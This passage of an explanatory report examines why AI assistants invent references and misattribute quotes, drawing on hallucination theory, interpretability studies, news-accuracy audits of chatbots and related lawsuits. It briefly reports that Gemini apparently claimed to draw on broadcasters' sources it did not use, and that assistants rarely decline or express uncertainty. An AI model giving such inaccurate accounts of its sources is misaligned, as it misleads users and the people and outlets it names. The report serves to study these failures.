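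They divide all plausible statements into valid ones, *V*, and errors, *E*. They then define a test called Is-It-Valid, in which half the items are valid statements from the training distribution and half are errors chosen at random. A language model "takes" this test through its probabilities: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The misclassification rate is the share of items that this rule gets wrong. Kalai and colleagues proved that for any model fresh from pretraining

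error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false. The last term, δ, also measures miscalibration. It compares the total probability that the model gives to the statements it classifies as valid with their total probability in the training distribution.

In a simple example, 1,000 equally common quotations each have 101 candidate speakers, only one of whom is right, which gives 1,000 valid pairings and 100,000 errors. The model has learned 800 of the quotations and gives each correct pairing its proper probability of 0.1%. The other 200 were absent from its training data, so it spreads the remaining 20% of probability evenly over all 20,200 of their pairings. Each of those gets slightly less than 1/100,000 and so counts as invalid. This classifies every error correctly but misclassifies 200 of the 1,000 valid pairings. Valid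 pairings make up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 10%. Here δ is zero, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 20% − 1%, or 19%. The actual rate is 19.8%, because the model picks the right speaker for an unseen quotation one time in 101.

In the same example, a model could avoid errors by generating only the 800 quotations it had learned. It would then give them 100% of its probability instead of 80%, so δ would be 20% and the bound would fall below zero. Pretraining penalizes such a model because it gives no probability to the other 200 quotations, which do occur in real text. Kalai and colleagues therefore say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training after pretraining.

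A further theorem covers questions that a model can answer with "I don't know". For arbitrary facts, the error rate is at least the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with a real answer, minus small correction terms and δ. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

When asked for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each invented a different one without using web search. DeepSeek's answer listed Harvard as the university and Llama's listed MIT, but Kalai earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon.

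In this account, rarity is only one cause of error. A model can also fit a pattern badly, or reproduce mistakes from its training data. The shortened Trudeau quote could be one of those reproduced mistakes.

### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

When developers train a base model further to turn it into a chatbot, one of their aims is usually to reduce hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests used to compare models work against this aim. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 10% chance of naming the right speaker, guessing earns 0.1 points on average and declining to answer earns none, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining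 and the tenth gave partial credit.

They propose stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, while a correct answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points, so a guess with a 60% chance of being right loses 0.6 points on average, and the model would score better by declining.

The arithmetic is sound, but Kalai and colleagues' argument is about incentives, and they did not train models under both kinds of scoring to compare them. The benchmarks they list consist largely of multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming, where an answer needs no citation. If these tests encourage invented references, they do so by encouraging specific answers in general.

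Chen and colleagues compared a base model, Qwen3-30B, with its chatbot version, which had extra training. The base model got the authors right in 10.3% of references and the chatbot in 9.1%, so the extra training made little difference to recall. However, the researchers asked for a fixed number of references, which left the models little room to decline. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of whether the extra training made guessing more common.

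### When a model recognises a name

Researchers have looked inside chatbots for what makes them decline some questions. They study *features*, which are patterns of internal activity that can be matched to a concept. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked small versions of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only on known entities, and others almost only on unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated a known-entity feature, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-entity feature.

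They then changed the features to test their effects. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the smallest chatbot, it refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. When they removed that feature's influence from the model's weights, refusals dropped sharply. Strengthening the known-entity feature made the chatbot invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player. The features also changed how much attention later parts of the network paid to the name, which is one step in how these models retrieve facts about it.

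*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial chatbot. The model seems to refuse by default. Its "can't answer" features activate when someone asks the assistant a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. The model answered "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it said it could find no record of such a person. When the researchers activated the "known answer" features for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

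The same mechanism can produce a false attribution. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. Asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of Lindsey's co-authors, it declined. Karpathy's name activated several of the features for familiar names, though more weakly than Jordan's did, and these suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers inhibited the familiar-name features strongly enough, the model declined here too. It had apparently treated a familiar name as a sign that it could list the person's papers.

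This is a plausible explanation of one error in one model. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also had to change the features far beyond their normal strength to get these effects. Activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan, which suggests that the account is missing other parts of the mechanism.

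Later tests support the distinction between recognising a name and having reliable facts about it. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) examined a family of Polish models of different sizes. At every size, the models' internal activity separated familiar from unfamiliar names almost perfectly, scoring 0.94 to 0.98 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet the number of familiar athletes they answered reliably about rose with model size from 0 to 19 out of 42, and the models said "I don't know" only twice in 2,520 answers.

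A model can also mistake a made-up name for one it knows. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise 14% to 20% of the made-up names they were given. If Lindsey's account is right, false recognition would remove the default refusal just as real recognition does.

### Asking the same question again

Agrawal and colleagues tested whether a model's answers could show which of its references were invented, without looking inside the model. They borrowed a technique from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and compare their stories. After a model had produced a title, they asked it in three separate sessions who wrote the paper, then had it estimate how far the lists of names overlapped. The lists should agree if the paper is real, but may differ if it is invented, because there are no authors to recall. The researchers also asked the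 model directly, ten times, whether the paper existed.

Of the models they tested, GPT-4 invented the lowest share of its titles, 47%, and a small Llama 2 model invented the highest, 77%. For GPT-4, comparing author lists separated real titles from invented ones with a score of 0.88, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, and asking the model outright scored 0.89. Comparing author lists worked better than asking outright for the older ChatGPT model and the largest Llama 2, and combining the two methods worked best for all three models.

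So GPT-4 contained information that could have exposed many of its invented references, but it generated them anyway. Agrawal and colleagues concluded that changing how models generate text could reduce the problem, but they were less sure whether models needed different training.

Checking whether a model names the same authors in separate sessions can miss invented references. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and, in all three sessions, credited it to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. For an invented title about exploratory data analysis, two of three sessions named John Tukey, who wrote the classic book on that subject. Consistent answers show that the model strongly associates a name with a title, which is different from recalling who wrote it. The check is therefore most likely to miss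 the most believable false attributions, those that name exactly the person a reader would expect.

A small pilot test of newer models, described in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), had the same difficulty. Researchers planted ten nonexistent references among citations from student dissertations. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all ten, and Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged nine, missing one whose title closely resembled that of a real publication. The models were judging other people's references and may have been able to search the web, so the results do not show whether they would have caught their own inventions from memory.

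Chen and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect from Qwen2.5-32B's internal activity whether each part of a reference, such as the author or title, was wrong. Probes scored 0.81 to 0.92 on the part they were trained on, but only 0.46 to 0.59, close to chance, on any other part. The model's activity contains signs that a particular part is invented, but apparently no general sign of invention that applies across parts.

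### Is false attribution predicted, or only error?

The theorems treat a quote credited to the wrong speaker the same way as a wrong birthday. They predict how many errors to expect but not which ones, so they cannot explain why an invented article on dams should carry the name of an environment reporter. The associations that Agrawal and colleagues observed explain this much better.

The statistical account and the account based on familiar names also differ on who is most likely to be misquoted. If rarity causes the errors, models should most often misquote the people who appear least in the training data. If recognising a name switches off refusal, obscure people like Batson are partly protected, and models should most often misquote well-known people whose words they have learned badly. The first prediction may hold for models that almost never decline, such as Bielik, and the second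 for chatbots trained to decline.

Neither prediction quite covers the *Guardian* case. Karpathy's name was in the question, where the model could recognise it, but ChatGPT generated the reporter's name itself. The experiments on familiar names do not show what happens to the default refusal when a name first appears in the middle of an answer.

Chen's results are the best evidence here that false attribution is partly a separate failure. If models had one general signal for invented content, a probe that detects invented titles should also detect invented authors, but it does not. Some of the difference may come from the method, since each probe was given only its own part of the reference, and names look different from years or titles. But accuracy also improved unevenly between the 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, rising from 20% to 53.5% on DOIs, the permanent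 identifiers of papers, but only from 7.1% to 13.1% on authors.

### Altered quotes with the source in view

These explanations are much less useful for understanding why a model misquotes a document it has been given. Kalai and Vempala's theorem is about facts missing from the training data. They see no clear statistical reason why misquotations of a supplied document must happen, since a program could compare the output with the source and discard the mistakes. Yet Perplexity changed Sharon Graham's phrase "savage pay cuts", which was in the article it cited.

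The later theory does allow for errors that contradict the prompt. For example, DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly answered that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds, when it contains one. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a poor model of the task, because DeepSeek-V3 processes the word in chunks, or tokens, such as "EEP" and "SEE" rather than in single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, gets it right. An altered quote is a similar error because the prompt contains everything the model needs. But a model can reproduce "savage pay cuts" token by token, so the division into tokens does not explain the change.

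A more likely cause is that journalists often paraphrase what people say. After "Graham condemned the", a close paraphrase may be almost as probable as the original words, and ordinary decoding is no stricter inside quotation marks than outside them.

Memory may also contribute to false attribution. *When the Text Is Silent* examines "memory shortcuts", in which a model answers a question about a well-known person from memory because the supplied text does not contain the answer. A model could do the same with quotations, filling a gap in an article with something the speaker is known for saying.

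Kalai and colleagues do not expect search to end guessing. If a search finds no clear answer, a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" still rewards a model for making one up.

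## 2024 to 2026: assistants that search the news

When ChatGPT invented *Guardian* articles in 2023, it was answering without searching the web. Most assistants that people use for news now search before they answer. Because they have real articles to cite, their typical error is to credit an article to the wrong outlet, give a link that doesn't work, or change the wording of a quote, rather than to invent a whole article.

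### From question to citation

Companies reveal little about how their assistants work, but the broad outline is the same. The assistant first turns the user's question into one or more search queries. A mistake in the question can carry over into the queries, so if a user credits a report to the wrong think tank, the assistant will probably search for that think tank. A question in Hindi may bring back mostly English pages.

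A search engine then returns pages, and software adds text from some of them to the model's input. The article the user needs may be missing because its publisher blocks the company's crawler, the program that collects web pages. A copy on another site may appear instead. The search can also return poor evidence, such as satire or a story years out of date.

When the model generates an answer from this material, it can reword a quote, attribute it to the wrong speaker or leave the speaker out. The Belgian broadcaster VRT quoted Tom Simonts, a financial economist, as saying that the AI revolution would not have happened without Nvidia. The EBU found that Gemini's answer attributed the remark to VRT itself.

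The answer also needs citations. If software copies the addresses from the search results, the links should work, but the pages may not support the sentences that cite them. If the model generates an address as text, it can invent one, just as it can invent a title.

When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, the answer relied on a satirical radio segment and presented its jokes as reporting. It also added the words "non, non" to a quote from the segment. The answer linked to a video by *The Telegraph*, a British newspaper, but the video contained none of this material.

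### Invented links to OpenAI's partners

By June 2024 OpenAI had signed licensing deals with several large publishers, and most of the announcements included a promise that ChatGPT would link to the publishers' articles. That month Nieman Lab, a Harvard-based site about journalism, reported that ChatGPT was giving invented web addresses for some of *Business Insider*'s biggest investigations. Its reporter then tested ChatGPT on other partners' articles and found invented links to at least ten more publications, including *The Wall Street Journal*, *Le Monde* and *El País*.

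The reporter mostly asked ChatGPT to search the web for a famous investigation and then link to the original. When the reporter asked about the fraud at the payments company Wirecard, ChatGPT correctly said the *Financial Times* broke the story, but its first links went to sites that had summarised the newspaper's work. When the reporter asked for the original, ChatGPT gave an address on the *Financial Times* site that led to an error page.

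Some of the invented addresses closely resembled the real ones. *The Atlantic* had investigated Books3, a database of copyrighted books that developers used to train language models. ChatGPT's address for the story had the correct site section, year and month, but it had "dataset" instead of "database" and ended with the wrong article number. Although the product could search, the model had apparently generated the address one probable part at a time, as it would a reference from memory.

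In March OpenAI had started to put some links in parentheses, with the name of the cited site as the linked text. These links were correct much more often than links elsewhere in the answers. OpenAI declined to explain how it produced either kind. Perhaps software copied most of the links in parentheses from the search results, while the model wrote the others itself.

OpenAI replied that it had not yet launched the citation features it had promised its partners. The missing features explain why the partners got no special treatment, but not why ChatGPT invented an address instead of giving none. The tests do not show how common the problem was, because the reporter picked the stories and kept asking for links. ChatGPT named the right outlet in almost every test, so a reader who hit an error page would usually still know which outlet's site to search.

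### A false headline under the BBC's name

In December 2024, within days of its British launch, Apple Intelligence falsely attributed a story to the BBC without searching the web. Apple Intelligence is a set of AI features for the iPhone that can group an app's notifications and summarise them together. Its summary of BBC notifications began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American health insurance executive, had not shot himself, and the BBC had never reported that he had. The rest of the summary, about Syria and South Korea, was accurate.

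BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline* describes a similar case from November. One notification combined three *New York Times* stories and read in part "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had reported that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. The BBC could not independently verify the screenshot of the notification, and Apple declined to comment on the BBC's complaint.

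Willison (2024) understood that the summaries came from a small, three-billion-parameter model running on the phone. The model's size may explain some of the mistakes, but the feature's design turned them into false attributions. The phone displayed the model's output under the BBC's name, so any error in a summary became a false statement about what the BBC had reported, without the model having to generate the words "according to the BBC".

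### Finding the source of a quote

The Tow Center's *How ChatGPT Search (Mis)represents Publisher Content* (2024) describes a more systematic test. The Tow Center, a digital journalism research centre at Columbia University, selected 20 publishers, some of which had deals with OpenAI, some of which were suing it, and others with no connection to it. The researchers took a passage from each of ten articles per publisher, pasted it into ChatGPT's new search product and asked for the source. They used only passages for which Google or Bing returned the original article in the top three results.

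ChatGPT's answer was wholly or partly wrong for 153 of the 200 quotes. It expressed doubt, or said it could not find the article, in only seven answers. Some of the 153 answers had only minor errors, since an answer with the right newspaper but the wrong date counted as partly wrong. But more than a third of all the answers contained an incorrect citation, such as one that attributed a quote from a letter in the *Orlando Sentinel* to an article in *Time*.

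ChatGPT also cited copies of articles instead of the originals. It attributed a *New York Times* report about an endangered whale to DMS Retail, a site that had plagiarised the whole article. The newspaper had blocked OpenAI's crawlers, so the copy may have been the only version ChatGPT could reach.

OpenAI objected that this was "an atypical test of our product" and that the Tow Center had withheld its data and methodology. The Tow Center replied that it had described its method to the company, though it had not shared the data before publication.

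The objection is fair about the error rate. Few people paste a paragraph into a chatbot and ask where it came from, so 153 errors out of 200 is a poor guide to how often ChatGPT credits the wrong outlet when someone asks about the news. The Tow Center later acknowledged that its test might not reflect typical use.

OpenAI's objection does not excuse the answers, because a system that cannot find an article can say so, however unusual the question. An ordinary search engine could do the task easily, and an editor would do the same task to check a quotation. Blocked crawlers could explain only a minority of the errors. Forty of the 200 quotes came from publishers that had blocked OpenAI's search crawler. Even if ChatGPT got all forty wrong, it still gave wrong or partly wrong answers for at least 113 of the other 160.

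The Tow Center's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, extended the test to eight search tools, with 200 queries for each. This time the researchers scored whether each tool had found the right article, publisher and web address. Over 60% of the answers were wrong, and error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity's free version to 94% for Grok 3, made by Elon Musk's xAI. DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant, credited 115 of its 200 excerpts to the wrong source. Grok 3's errors were more often in its links. Its citations led to error pages 154 times, sometimes even when it had identified the article correctly.

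Most of the tools rarely indicated that an answer might be wrong or declined to give one. ChatGPT identified 134 articles incorrectly, expressed uncertainty 15 times and never declined to answer. Copilot was the exception, declining more questions than it answered. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more correct answers than the free ones but also more wrong ones, because they declined less often. A publisher's deal with an AI company did not guarantee accurate credit. ChatGPT correctly identified only one of ten excerpts from the *San Francisco Chronicle*, whose owner had a deal with OpenAI.

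The researchers ran each query once, and the answers can vary. In the earlier test, they had asked ChatGPT twice about the same *Washington Post* passage. It credited *The New York Times* the first time and correctly identified the article the second. Each tool's exact score is therefore uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the wide gap between Perplexity and Grok 3.

### Ordinary questions about the news

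Studies by the BBC and the EBU tested assistants in conditions closer to normal use. The BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website, asked them about the news and had its journalists review the answers. In February 2025 it announced that 51% of the answers had significant problems, Nieman Lab reported. *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* (Tobitt, 2025) gives rates ranging from just above 40% for Perplexity to more than 60% for Gemini.

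One of those errors attributed false medical advice to Britain's National Health Service. Research Live's *BBC research finds ‘significant issues’ over accuracy of AI responses* quotes a Gemini answer saying the NHS recommends that smokers who want to quit use methods other than vaping. The NHS does recommend vaping as a way to stop smoking.

For the larger EBU study, 22 broadcasters asked the free versions of the same four assistants 30 questions in May and June 2025. The questions came from real searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Broadcasters that normally blocked AI crawlers unblocked them for the test. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced each one. They found significant problems in 45% of the answers, most often with sourcing.

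Of the 2,709 answers, 1,053 contained at least one direct quote. The journalists compared each quote with the cited source and checked who had said it.

| Assistant | Answers | Answers with a quote | Answers with a significant quote error | Share of answers with a quote | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 675 | 190 | 8 | 4% | 1.2% |
| ChatGPT | 678 | 262 | 28 | 11% | 4.1% |
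| Perplexity | 681 | 311 | 33 | 11% | 4.8% |
| Gemini | 675 | 290 | 59 | 20% | 8.7% |
| **All** | **2,709** | **1,053** | **128** | **12%** | **4.7%** |

Copilot did best on both rates. It also gave the shortest answers and quoted least, which accounts for part of its advantage in the rate calculated over all answers.

The 12% excludes lesser faults, meaning those that would not materially mislead a reader. That standard is reasonable for a paraphrase but lenient for a direct quote. The journalists recorded "some issues" with quotes in a further 291 answers, so about 40% of the answers with quotes had a problem. Of Gemini's 290 answers with quotes, they found only 99 without a problem.

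The quote from Sharon Graham that Perplexity altered shows how far wording can drift from a page the assistant has cited. Here is the BBC article's version beside the one that Perplexity listed under the heading "Key Quotes":

| Graham, as the BBC reported her | Graham, as Perplexity quoted her |
|---|---|
| "our members can't afford to have | "Our members cannot withstand |
| savage pay cuts of up to £8,000 | drastic pay reductions of up to £8,000 |
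| with no mitigation" | without any compensation" |

The paraphrase kept the sum of money but changed almost everything else. "Savage" was Graham's own word, and the new wording made her sound more like an official. "Mitigation" could mean anything that softened the cuts, whereas "compensation" suggests payment.

The search had found the right article here, as it had when ChatGPT attributed Yulia Svyrydenko's words "balanced and fair" to President Zelensky. Both errors arose when the model wrote the answer.

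The journalists also noted that 54% of Gemini's answers contained attributions, such as "according to RTVE and other sources", that were wrong or impossible to verify, compared with at most 4% for any other assistant. When CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini repeatedly credited CBC News for its account, but none of its five links led to CBC.

The wording of the test may have encouraged this. Each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and the EBU suspects that Gemini claimed to do so without actually using them. The 54% is therefore better evidence of what happens when users ask for a particular outlet, and is doubtful as an estimate for other questions.

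### Did the assistants improve?

Only the BBC took part in both rounds, which were about six months apart. The share of answers in its tests with significant problems fell from 51% of 362 in the first round to 37% of 237 in the second. The improvement may be greater than it looks, because the BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second.

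However, the second set of questions may have been easier. With so many broadcasters involved, the organisers had to settle them further in advance, so the questions were less likely to cover fast-moving stories, which these assistants are known to handle badly. Accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, a difference that could be due to chance in samples of this size. The comparison has no separate figure for quotes.

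Over the same period, the share of questions the assistants declined to answer fell from 3% in the first BBC round to 0.5% in the EBU study. Fewer refusals help users when evidence is available, but they also mean that an assistant will answer when its search has found nothing suitable. Perplexity, for example, found no reports from the Georgian broadcaster GPB about Musk's gesture, yet concluded that, according to GPB, Musk had not given a Nazi salute.

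When the EBU published these results in October 2025, OpenAI had already replaced the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. The EBU and its members are looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis.

### Most errors begin with the search

Assistants had become much better at finding facts in the day's news by early 2026. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six models with web search over 14 days in February. Each day they generated 150 multiple-choice questions from new articles by six of the BBC's regional services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. That produced 12,600 answers. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 95.6%, followed closely by Grok 4. GPT-5 scored 85.0%, and the older GPT-4o mini scored 69.0%.

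Three language models then classified the 1,497 errors. In 38.8%, the assistant had failed to find relevant material, and in another 32.7% it had found a page on the right subject with different details. These retrieval problems made up 71.5% of the errors. The assistant had misread the correct source in only 3.3%, and had attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place in 4.5%. All three models agreed on only about half of the errors, so the percentages for the smaller categories are approximate.

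A model that retrieves the wrong page can make a false attribution even if it reads that page correctly. One BBC Hindi article put Indians at 7% of the world's merchant sailors, while English-language sources gave 10–12%. If a user asked what the BBC article said, a model that found only the English-language sources would report their figure and wrongly credit it to the BBC.

Suzgun and colleagues describe "quote-attribution displacement", in which a model without the right article answers from general knowledge of the subject instead of recovering what the speaker claimed. The answer may be a sensible statement about the topic that the speaker never made.

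Every model was least accurate in Hindi, where overall accuracy was 79%, compared with 89% to 91% in the other languages. The models wrote fluent Hindi, but when answering Hindi questions they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The researchers sent all their queries from servers in the United States, which may have made English results more likely. The Hindi questions were also more often about local events, and the models were less accurate on such questions in every language.

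These findings seem to conflict with the EBU's examples, in which models misquoted pages they had already found. The test format probably explains the difference. A model choosing among five printed options cannot reword a quote, so a multiple-choice test cannot detect the kind of error Perplexity made with Graham's words. When Suzgun and colleagues repeated the test for one day without the options, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%, but they still graded answers on meaning, not exact wording. Their results show that search is the main obstacle to getting facts right, but not how often an assistant quotes accurately once it has the right page.

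### When the question contains the false attribution

Suzgun and colleagues also introduced a mistake into each of 100 questions about American and Canadian news by changing one detail. One article reported that the White House had started or completed 53% of the policies in Project 2025, a conservative plan for government, and credited the figure to the Center for Progressive Reform. The altered question asked for the percentage "according to the Heritage Foundation". A model that matches only the number will choose 53% and so confirm the false attribution to the Heritage Foundation.

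The study added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer", and tested four models that had scored between 88% and 96% on normal questions. Grok 4 fell to 70% and GPT-5 to 19%, close to the 17% expected from random choice. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro detected it most often, but still accepted it 20% of the time.

Assistants that noticed the mistake did not always answer correctly. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% of the false premises but answered only 46% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 flagged only 59% but scored highest, because its search often recovered the right facts. A flag may help the user even when the answer is wrong, since someone who learns that the Heritage Foundation may not be the source can check.

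The researchers treat these questions as a stress test, not an estimate of everyday errors. A language model wrote the alterations, which were meant to be subtle. But people often search for a remark because they half remember who made it, and an assistant that accepts their guess will repeat it in an answer with a citation.

### Credit that disappears

An assistant can also avoid naming the wrong source by naming none. Hagar and colleagues describe one way this happens, "attribution drift", in which a model presents a senator's opinion as fact. The models they tested also sometimes used cautious phrases such as "is seen as" without saying who held the view.

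The EBU's journalists found the same fault in news answers. Copilot's answer stated as fact that NATO membership offers "the best security guarantees in modern history", a claim from a Czech broadcaster's interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra. If the answer cites the broadcaster but leaves out Vondra, readers may wrongly attribute his opinion to the broadcaster.

Hagar and colleagues found errors in 2 of 15 answers from NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its statements, and in 10 of 25 answers from ChatGPT and Gemini combined. The researchers think the citations helped, but the tools also differed in other ways, and the sample is too small to show whether the citations reduced errors.

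In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) of McGill University measured on a larger scale how often models fail to credit news sources. They asked models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI about 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search turned off. When a story was old enough to be in the training data, the models showed at least partial knowledge of it in 74% of their answers, and 92% of those answers gave no source.

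Not naming a source is not necessarily a fault. If training does little to connect a fact with the document it came from, a model that names a newspaper from memory may well name the wrong one. Bridgman and Owen themselves could not tell which sources the models had learned from, because news agencies and Wikipedia cover many of the same events.

An assistant with search has the pages and their addresses, so it can name its sources. Bridgman and Owen turned search on and asked the cheaper model from each company about 140 recent articles from seven Canadian outlets. When they asked about the topic without requesting sources, 52% of the answers linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named any Canadian source in the text. Depending on the model, between 1% and 16% named the outlet that had published the article.

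The models named the outlet much more often when the question mentioned it and asked for citations. Grok named it in 74% of its answers to these questions and Claude in 97%. Bridgman and Owen conclude that models can give proper credit and that companies have chosen not to make it the default.

Their figures support the second part of that conclusion better than the first. If a user asks about the *Toronto Star*'s reporting, a model can name the *Star* by repeating the question, whatever pages it has found. When asked this way, Gemini named the outlet in 95% of its answers but linked to any Canadian news site in only 69%. The EBU had already found an earlier version of Gemini crediting broadcasters when asked to but linking to other sites. Instructing models to name sources more often could therefore replace some missing attributions with false ones, unless the software also checks that the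 named outlet published the page the claim came from.

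## 2023 to 2026: the people and publishers named go to court

In *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge fined the lawyers who had cited cases ChatGPT had invented, but OpenAI was not a party. People and publishers named in false attributions have sued the AI companies themselves. Some say a chatbot credited them with things they never wrote. Others say it accused them of crimes and cited a source that had not made the accusation.

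American law has no general rule against crediting people with words that are not theirs. British law comes closer, because the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 gives people a right not to have a literary work falsely attributed to them as its author. The main lawsuits over chatbots are American, so the plaintiffs have had to use older laws on reputation, trademarks and the commercial use of names.

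### What each law requires

| Law | What the plaintiff must show | Must the content be false? | Must it be damaging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | Someone else received a false statement about the plaintiff that harms the plaintiff's reputation, and the publisher was at fault | Yes | Yes |
| False designation of origin (Lanham Act) | The defendant used the plaintiff's trademark commercially without consent, in a way likely to confuse people about who produced or approved something | No | No |
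| Trademark dilution (Lanham Act) | The defendant's commercial use of a famous trademark is likely to make it less distinctive or harm its reputation | No | Only to the trademark |
| Right of publicity (state laws) | The defendant used the plaintiff's name or likeness commercially without consent | No | Usually not |
| Accuracy rule of the GDPR (EU) | An organisation processes inaccurate information about an identifiable living person | Yes, but a wrong attribution may be enough | Not if the person only wants a correction |

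If a chatbot credits an accurate, well-written article to a *Guardian* reporter who didn't write it, the reporter would have a weak defamation case because the article harms nobody's reputation. *The Guardian* could still argue under the Lanham Act, the main American trademark law, that the chatbot had put the newspaper's name on someone else's product. When ChatGPT accused Jonathan Turley of harassment and cited an invented *Washington Post* article, it gave Turley a possible defamation claim and the *Post* a possible trademark claim.

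An invented quote can also defame its supposed speaker. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the US Supreme Court recognised that a fabricated quote can injure someone even if its claim is true, because the words themselves may reflect badly on the speaker. But the court held that deliberately changing a public figure's words does not count as knowing falsehood unless the change materially alters their meaning. By that standard, Perplexity's rewording of Sharon Graham's "savage pay cuts" would probably not be defamatory.

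Trademark law offers people much less protection when a chatbot leaves out their name. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), the Supreme Court barred Lanham Act claims that rest only on a defendant presenting the plaintiff's text or film as its own. A newspaper may therefore have a stronger trademark claim over an invented article credited to it than over its real reporting repeated without credit. Copyright law may help if the chatbot copied the wording, but developers still have some reason under trademark law to leave out a source's name when they doubt the attribution.

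Most of the rulings so far have come early in the cases. On a motion to dismiss, an American judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. If the case continues, the two sides exchange evidence in a stage called discovery. Either side can then ask for summary judgment, a decision without a trial.

### Invented articles under newspapers' names

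The ruling that deals most directly with invented articles came in a suit against Cohere, a Canadian AI company. Fourteen publishers, including *The Guardian*, *The Atlantic* and the *Toronto Star*, sued it in New York in February 2025, mainly for copyright infringement. Their *Complaint* (2025) also alleges that when web search is turned off and users ask for an article, Cohere's chatbot, Command, often invents the whole text.

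In the publishers' main example, the user asked for a real *Guardian* article from October 2024 about survivors of the attack on the Nova music festival in Israel. Command instead produced an article about "Nova Scotia massacre survivors", referring to a 2020 mass shooting in Canada. The model had apparently continued "Nova" with the more familiar "Scotia". It dated the article June 2022 and gave it the byline of Luke Harding, a real *Guardian* reporter. It also attributed "The pain will never leave", a quote from the real headline, to Tom Bagley, who had died in the Canadian shooting.

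Cohere asked the court to dismiss the trademark claims. It argued that Command uses a newspaper's name only to identify the article that the user requested. The law often permits this as *nominative fair use*, which is why a garage can advertise that it repairs Volkswagens. Cohere also pointed out that the publishers' own investigators had obtained the examples, and that the publishers had not identified any real customer who was confused. It said that a one-off answer to one person is not a product on sale under the newspaper's name. According to MediaPost's *Court Tosses Cohere's Motion To Dismiss Publishers' Scraping Case*, Cohere also describes its business as privately deployed AI for companies.

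Judge McMahon (2025), in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*, rejected these arguments at that stage. She called the publishers' case "a classic passing-off claim", meaning that Cohere had allegedly presented its own product as theirs. She agreed with the publishers that Cohere's reasoning would let any company put Chanel's name on handbags Chanel did not make. *Dastar* did not bar the claim, because it concerned the opposite practice of presenting someone else's work as one's own.

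In considering whether users could be confused, McMahon noted that the names in Command's answers were identical to the publishers' trademarks. The publishers had also announced licensing deals with other AI companies, which made it more plausible that a user would think an article was authentic. In experiments, readers trusted invalid references as much as valid ones, which also suggests that users could be confused, though the experiments did not test whole articles.

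The ruling does not establish that Cohere infringed anyone's trademark, and the publishers still have to prove their allegations. McMahon doubted that nominative fair use applied but left the question open. Law360's entry for *Advance Local Media LLC et al v. Cohere Inc* showed no later decision as of May 2026.

*The New York Times* had raised a similar complaint in its December 2023 suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Most of that case is about copyright, but the newspaper also alleges trademark dilution. One of its examples is a supposed January 2020 *Times* article linking orange juice to a type of lymphoma, which the *Times* says it never published. A GPT model cited the article when asked for an essay on major newspapers' reporting of such a link. The prompt assumed that the reporting existed, so the example is better evidence of how the model handles false premises than of how it behaves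 in ordinary use.

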